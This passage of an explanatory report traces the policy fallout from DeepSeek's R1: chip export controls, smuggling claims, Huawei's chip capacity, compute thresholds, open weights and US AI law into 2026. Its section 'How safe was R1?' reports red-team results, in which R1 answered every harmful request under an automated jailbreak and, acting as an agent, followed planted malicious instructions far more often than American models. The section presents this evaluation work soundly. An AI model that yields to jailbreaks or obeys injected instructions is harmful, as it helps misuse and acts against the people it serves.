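The number of chips DeepSeek owned was itself in dispute. Amodei relied on a report from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the cost estimates by Patel and colleagues, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. He estimated that the chips had cost about $1 billion and that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. DeepSeek hadn't confirmed the number, and Amodei said he couldn't be certain of it.

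Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had said that all 50,000 chips were H100s, which would have made them contraband. Thompson guessed that Wang had misread a post by Patel about "Hopper" chips in general. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay, which described a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei put the number of H100s at about 10,000 and said someone must have smuggled them or bought them through a shell company in another country.

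Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls. In April, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported no technical evidence of evasion and calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. It added that the chips used to train a model are hard to identify from the finished model. Smuggled H100s may therefore have helped DeepSeek's research, but V3 didn't require them.

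Amodei was willing to assume some smuggling because he did not think it showed that the controls were useless. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips are hard to move in secret. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He thought American companies would have them, and that whether Chinese companies did too would depend on the controls.

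If they did, Amodei foresaw a "bipolar world" in which both countries had such systems and China, with its large industrial base, might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If they didn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might then make their lead permanent, because AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced controls could prevent the bipolar outcome.

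If Chinese companies can rent a million chips, they don't have to smuggle them. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that they could legally use banned chips through cloud services, and that a bill to stop this had passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. When ChinaTalk asked about this, Amodei said it worried him less, because an American supplier can cut off a cloud customer at once, whereas a company that owns chips can train one model after another. But he acknowledged that the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

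Amodei also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Thompson had called Anthropic probably the biggest loser of that weekend. In *My conversation with China's Victor*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, pointed out that stronger controls would help Anthropic. He also doubted that the best AI would need millions of chips, and offered to bet $100,000 that the superhuman AI Amodei described would not exist by the end of 2027. Amodei's interest is a reason to check his numbers, especially the private ones about Sonnet, but researchers with no stake in Anthropic reached similar conclusions about the controls.

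Mowshowitz objected from the safety side to what Amodei wanted the chips for. In *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, he supported the controls and agreed that R1 did not discredit them. But he read Amodei's essay as a call to race for a decisive advantage over China by having AI systems improve themselves, which he considered extremely dangerous. He found such "jingoism" alarming from a company founded to make AI safe. He thought Americans were close to making two opposite mistakes, dropping the controls or rushing to build superhuman AI without knowing how to control it.

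Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level, neither could risk slowing down. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States might spend six months of it making its systems safe. He admitted that this plan might be futile. It also depends on the leading companies agreeing to use the time that way, and Amodei suggested a law that would bind them all.

### Why supporters expected the controls to work later

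Companies keep using the chips they already have, so a ban takes years to have its full effect. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the first generation since the stricter rules of October 2023, were only beginning to reach American data centres when DeepSeek released R1. Heim and Huang wrote that Chinese data centres still had tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. They expected Chinese companies to struggle when expanding or replacing old equipment.

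This made it premature to say the controls had failed, but it also made the supporters' position hard to test in January 2025. Supporters could take poor results from Chinese companies as evidence that the controls were working, and good results as a sign that the controls needed more time. The argument is only useful if it sets a date, and the foundation's two to three years from October 2023 would end in late 2026.

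Supporters of the controls especially liked to quote Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Before V3's release, he had told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. This is good evidence because Liang had direct knowledge, although a Chinese executive might also have reasons to complain about American policy. His statement is in tension with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. If Liang was right, the controls were already hurting DeepSeek, and a shortage of chips may have shaped its work more than Amodei allowed.

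Heim and Huang also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power to get the same results, and took this as an admission of a fourfold disadvantage in compute. Liang said the reason was that Chinese companies' training methods were half as efficient and that they needed twice as much data. He was describing a gap in technique that would worsen the effects of any chip shortage but that the controls had not caused.

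AI companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. They typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve users, according to Heim and Huang, and reasoning models add to that demand. Running models also produces examples for training the next ones. A chip shortage could therefore hold back Chinese AI as a whole even if one company built an excellent model. DeepSeek's own service slowed down and limited new registrations in the week of the crash. The company blamed a cyberattack, but a surge of users on too few chips would have looked much the same.

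### Chips and policy since R1

The Trump administration at first did what supporters of the controls wanted. In April 2025 it required licences for sales of the H20 to China, which stopped them. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chips. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules accordingly in January 2026. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the government had banned from sale to China in 2022, and has more memory.

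These decisions were a political victory for opponents of the controls, but they provide little evidence about whether strict controls work, since the government stopped applying them strictly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposed the H200 decision. It calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. China's reluctance to buy the H20 supports Thompson's warning that the controls would encourage a Chinese rival to Nvidia, since Beijing seemed prepared to accept a shortage in order to build one.

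By late 2026 that rival was still small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which is about 1.6 times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly owned in January 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, far below the millions of chips that Amodei thought superhuman AI would need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

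This supports Amodei's prediction that Huawei would not catch up soon. However, Horinger runs on Huawei's chips, so it is a better measure of Chinese chip production than of all the chips Chinese companies can use, which include Nvidia chips they bought or rent.

The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's output in 2028 would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. The ban seems to have had a large effect even though, as RAND complained in 2025, reports of it appeared five months before the ban itself, which gave Chinese companies time to build up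 stocks.

Chinese engineers' work with the chips they have gives critics of the controls better evidence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, a company can train a very large model without Nvidia chips, as the Chinese engineer had expected.

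DeepSeek has adapted later models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Thompson had predicted in January 2025 that DeepSeek's methods would work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Supporters of the controls had expected a chip shortage to hurt most in running models for users. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, whose software Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them.

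## Did R1 show that AI regulation could not work?

Unlike export controls, which restrict chips that have to cross a border, AI safety laws mostly restrict a country's own companies, so a foreign rival's success can make the laws look like a handicap. People who drew that conclusion from R1 often conflated three claims: that American rules had slowed American companies while China raced ahead, that trying to control AI is futile because nobody can recall published weights, and that closed models and calls for caution mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

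David Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Chinese rules are largely about political content, though, so they don't show that DeepSeek faced the same demands as OpenAI. Rampell went further than Sacks, writing that the order sought to "constrain compute under an arbitrary threshold" and to bar open source as a threat to national security.

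### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but it did not limit compute or require permission to train or release a model. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s or more also had to report them.

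Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies share information about their models. AEI's *AI's Emerging Paradox* correctly describes this use of the law as new, and companies had reason to dislike it, but the paper is wrong that the order made them share access to the models.

On open weights, the order only commissioned a study, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the benefits and risks. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) describes the department's task as a marginal risk analysis, an assessment of how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do without it. In July 2024, a week after Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the department published its report and recommended no restrictions for the time being. Rampell was therefore wrong that the order barred open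 source, although developers could reasonably worry that the study would lead to limits later.

The order was in force for less than 15 months, and by outside estimates no company released a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in that time. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalised them. Companies preparing larger models still had to report on them, which took some staff time, but the leading companies already ran safety tests. Neither Sacks nor Rampell named an American model that the order had delayed.

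### Would stricter rules have handed China the lead?

The economist Noah Smith made a better argument, about what such rules would do in future. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, he wrote that reporting requirements and legal liability both slow companies down by adding costs, and that liability slows them more. Because the US government can only slow American models, he argued, Chinese companies would use the delay to take the lead. Smith concluded that this had doomed Biden's order from the start, along with SB 1047, a California bill on liability for AI disasters that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. He suggested that the government instead pay for research into making AI systems act as people intend, or for monitoring whether they do.

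Smith supported some government action, including export controls on chips. He thought the United States could keep hardware scarce but could not keep algorithms secret for long. This weakens his case against safety rules. If export controls give American companies a lead, those companies can use some of that time for testing. A rule would put China ahead only if it delayed American companies by more than their lead, and Smith didn't estimate how long complying with any rule would take. His argument is strong against a long pause by one country alone, but weak against a requirement to report test results.

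### How V3 slipped under the threshold

R1 gave critics of regulation a stronger argument about where the order set its threshold. V3's training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the order's threshold of 10²⁶. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added only about 5% to the GPU hours. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but V3 used only a third of that. A model about as good as o1 could therefore have avoided both sets of duties.

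Compute thresholds use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, as RAND's figures imply, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a little over three years from now. Reasoning models add to the problem because they also gain ability from the compute they use while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. So does distillation, which lets developers build capable small models with little compute.

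Newsom had made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 four months before R1, warning that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. R1 became a famous example for people who already held this view.

Defenders of thresholds replied much as Amodei had about chips, arguing that companies would combine DeepSeek's methods with more compute to train stronger models. With those methods, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million H800 hours and cost about $170 million at the same assumed rent. The biggest American companies could afford that in 2025, and the resulting model would cross the threshold and would probably be much better than R1.

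This reply is sound if the main danger comes from whichever models are currently strongest, but much weaker if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, because cheaper models will eventually reach that level. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold or adding other tests. The EU law lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that also covered models distilled from very large ones if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

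### Can a government restrict a model anyone can download?

Ben Thompson said there was "no stopping this train" in answer to a question about AI catastrophe. He took the possibility seriously. In a passage that Gruber quoted, he described models teaching other models as "the assembly of an AI takeoff scenario in realtime". A takeoff is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. But he thought this made openness more important, because the world would be safer with many AIs than with a few under an unaccountable board.

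Some who doubted that governments could contain AI were not accelerationists. A New York Times opinion piece, *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, argued that Biden's chip controls and safety mandates rested on the same faulty logic as Trump's backing of Stargate as a way to preserve the American advantage.

The financial journalist Joe Weisenthal explained that the government could remove DeepSeek's app from app stores, as some people were already suggesting, but could not stop anyone from running the model on their own computer.

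People on the safety side replied that a law can reduce the use of a model without eliminating it. If hosting a particular model became illegal, nearly all companies, research labs and cloud providers would stop, and so would most individuals. R1's size makes this more plausible, because the full model takes up about 700 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users depend on somebody else's servers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who did not want to restrict R1 itself, thought such a law would make a large practical difference, but admitted that it would not stop determined people.

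It is a serious admission, because a terrorist group or a foreign government is the sort of user that safety advocates worry about. Restricting hosts would probably prevent much careless or casual misuse. But for a model that could help kill thousands of people, the only reliable time to act is before somebody publishes the weights. The fact that nobody can recall R1 is therefore a reason to test models before release, though accelerationists cited it as a reason not to bother with controls.

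Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from 2026, is less worried about open models taking over than about people misusing them, including for hacking and bioterrorism. It estimates that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If a new ability turned out to be dangerous, the companies with closed models would probably discover it first and have six months to warn everyone else. However, the warning would help only if someone acted on it, and six months is a short time to pass a law.

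Roon, the OpenAI employee who had speculated about Nvidia's share price, wrote that open weights distribute power "to the compute-rich", since a company with a million chips can run far more copies of a free model than a student can. This is a good objection to Thompson's hope that openness would prevent a few companies from dominating AI. But the student is still better off with the free model than without it, and Roon worked for a company that had closed models and a great deal of compute.

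Safety advocates also thought the competition R1 had set off would make it harder to take precautions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, congratulated DeepSeek and said OpenAI would "pull up" (bring forward) some releases. Mowshowitz took this to mean OpenAI would go faster and take fewer precautions. Altman hadn't mentioned precautions, but less time before a release usually means less time for testing.

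### Did caution only protect the leaders?

Thompson had long suspected that the early winners in AI were eager to alarm Washington because regulation tends to protect incumbents. After R1, he recalled that OpenAI had at first withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 on safety grounds. Six years later anyone could download a far better model, so he considered OpenAI's attempt at control a complete failure. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar accusation in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*. He wrote that some American companies had pushed for rules against open source by "hyping up hypothetical AI dangers such as human extinction". He warned that if the United States held back open models, many businesses would end up using models that reflected China's values.

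R1 did show that keeping a model closed gives a company only a short lead. On 31 January Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company released two open-weights models that August. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta already published its models, told investors that there would be "an open source standard globally", according to Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*. He presented this as a matter of national advantage.

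The claim that the leading companies wanted strict rules is much harder to support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did Andreessen's firm, a16z. V3's small training run makes compute thresholds look too high, but it also counts against the idea that they protect incumbents, because a rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations applies to the largest companies and exempts a competitor that uses as little compute as V3 did.

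In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI, a market leader, asked for relief from state AI laws, citing DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was shrinking (Lehane, 2025). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had already warned on 31 January that some people would use DeepSeek as a reason for "eliminating domestic oversight and allowing Big Tech to become more powerful" (Wheeler, 2025).

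### How safe was R1?

Caution is justified if the models are dangerous, whatever the companies' motives. In late January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 random requests from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated method to get around R1's refusals, and the model gave a harmful answer to all 50 requests.

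| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

R1 did worst, but only two requests behind Llama, and GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, wasn't much better. The test measured how easily people could talk a model into answering, not how much its answers would help a criminal.

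Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse on this test than basically any other Anthropic had tried, and had no safeguards at all against giving out such information. He didn't think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, but he thought they might become dangerous. Amodei was describing a competitor's model, and he didn't publish the questions or the scores.

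Other researchers found that R1 withheld information about politically sensitive subjects. It seemed not to know about them when asked in the ordinary way, but when the researchers used a prompt that steered its written reasoning, it produced a list of subjects to avoid, including misconduct by the Chinese government. The Center for AI Policy's *A 'Wake-up Call' for AI* took this as evidence that the law should require developers of advanced models to be more transparent. R1 is an awkward example for that argument, since DeepSeek shows users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid in o1, and this may be partly why the researchers found the list so easily.

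In its revised paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated R1's safety without extra filters as moderate and about the same as GPT-4o's, which roughly agrees with the Cisco results. Later that month the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including an update of R1 from May. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer, DeepSeek's were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

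CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which was promoting American AI, and some of the American models were newer than the updated R1. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large for either fact to explain. DeepSeek had evidently put much less effort into safeguards than its American competitors. Better safeguards would have had only a limited effect, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

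### American AI law after R1

People often credit R1 with policies that were already on their way. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. He signed his own order on "global dominance" in AI on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell. The law firm Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* (2025) said the release called his hands-off approach into question and might push him away from it.

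Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's view at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the incumbent is the one that would benefit. This was close to Thompson's argument about OpenAI, but Vance had said much the same in a Senate hearing in July 2024, before R1 made the subject more topical. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

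R1 more plausibly influenced the fight over state AI laws. Dean Ball responded to it by calling for a federal law to override the most damaging state AI rules. He presented this as a matter of national security and economic competitiveness. Ball joined the White House that April and helped write its July AI Action Plan, which encouraged open weights. In May, the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban often cited competition with China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

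In September 2025, eight months after R1, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and New York's governor signed one similar to California's later that month.

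Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes administration officials in 2026 pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills. At the same time, the White House was discussing government review of powerful new models before their release, an idea from the Biden years that Trump's officials had once mocked. Sacks had taken R1 as proof that Trump was right to drop Biden's approach, but little more than a year later Trump was considering part of it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a general AI safety law nor a general ban on state ones.

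Opponents of regulation had become better organised by August 2025, when a16z helped to finance Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Thompson was still making his argument about incumbents in July 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes an article in which he called for looser limits on what Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol could do in cybersecurity, and for American makers of open-weights models to compete on equal terms with Chinese ones. He blamed the government for listening to the leading labs' "histrionics" and said this had left American companies dependent on China for their defences.
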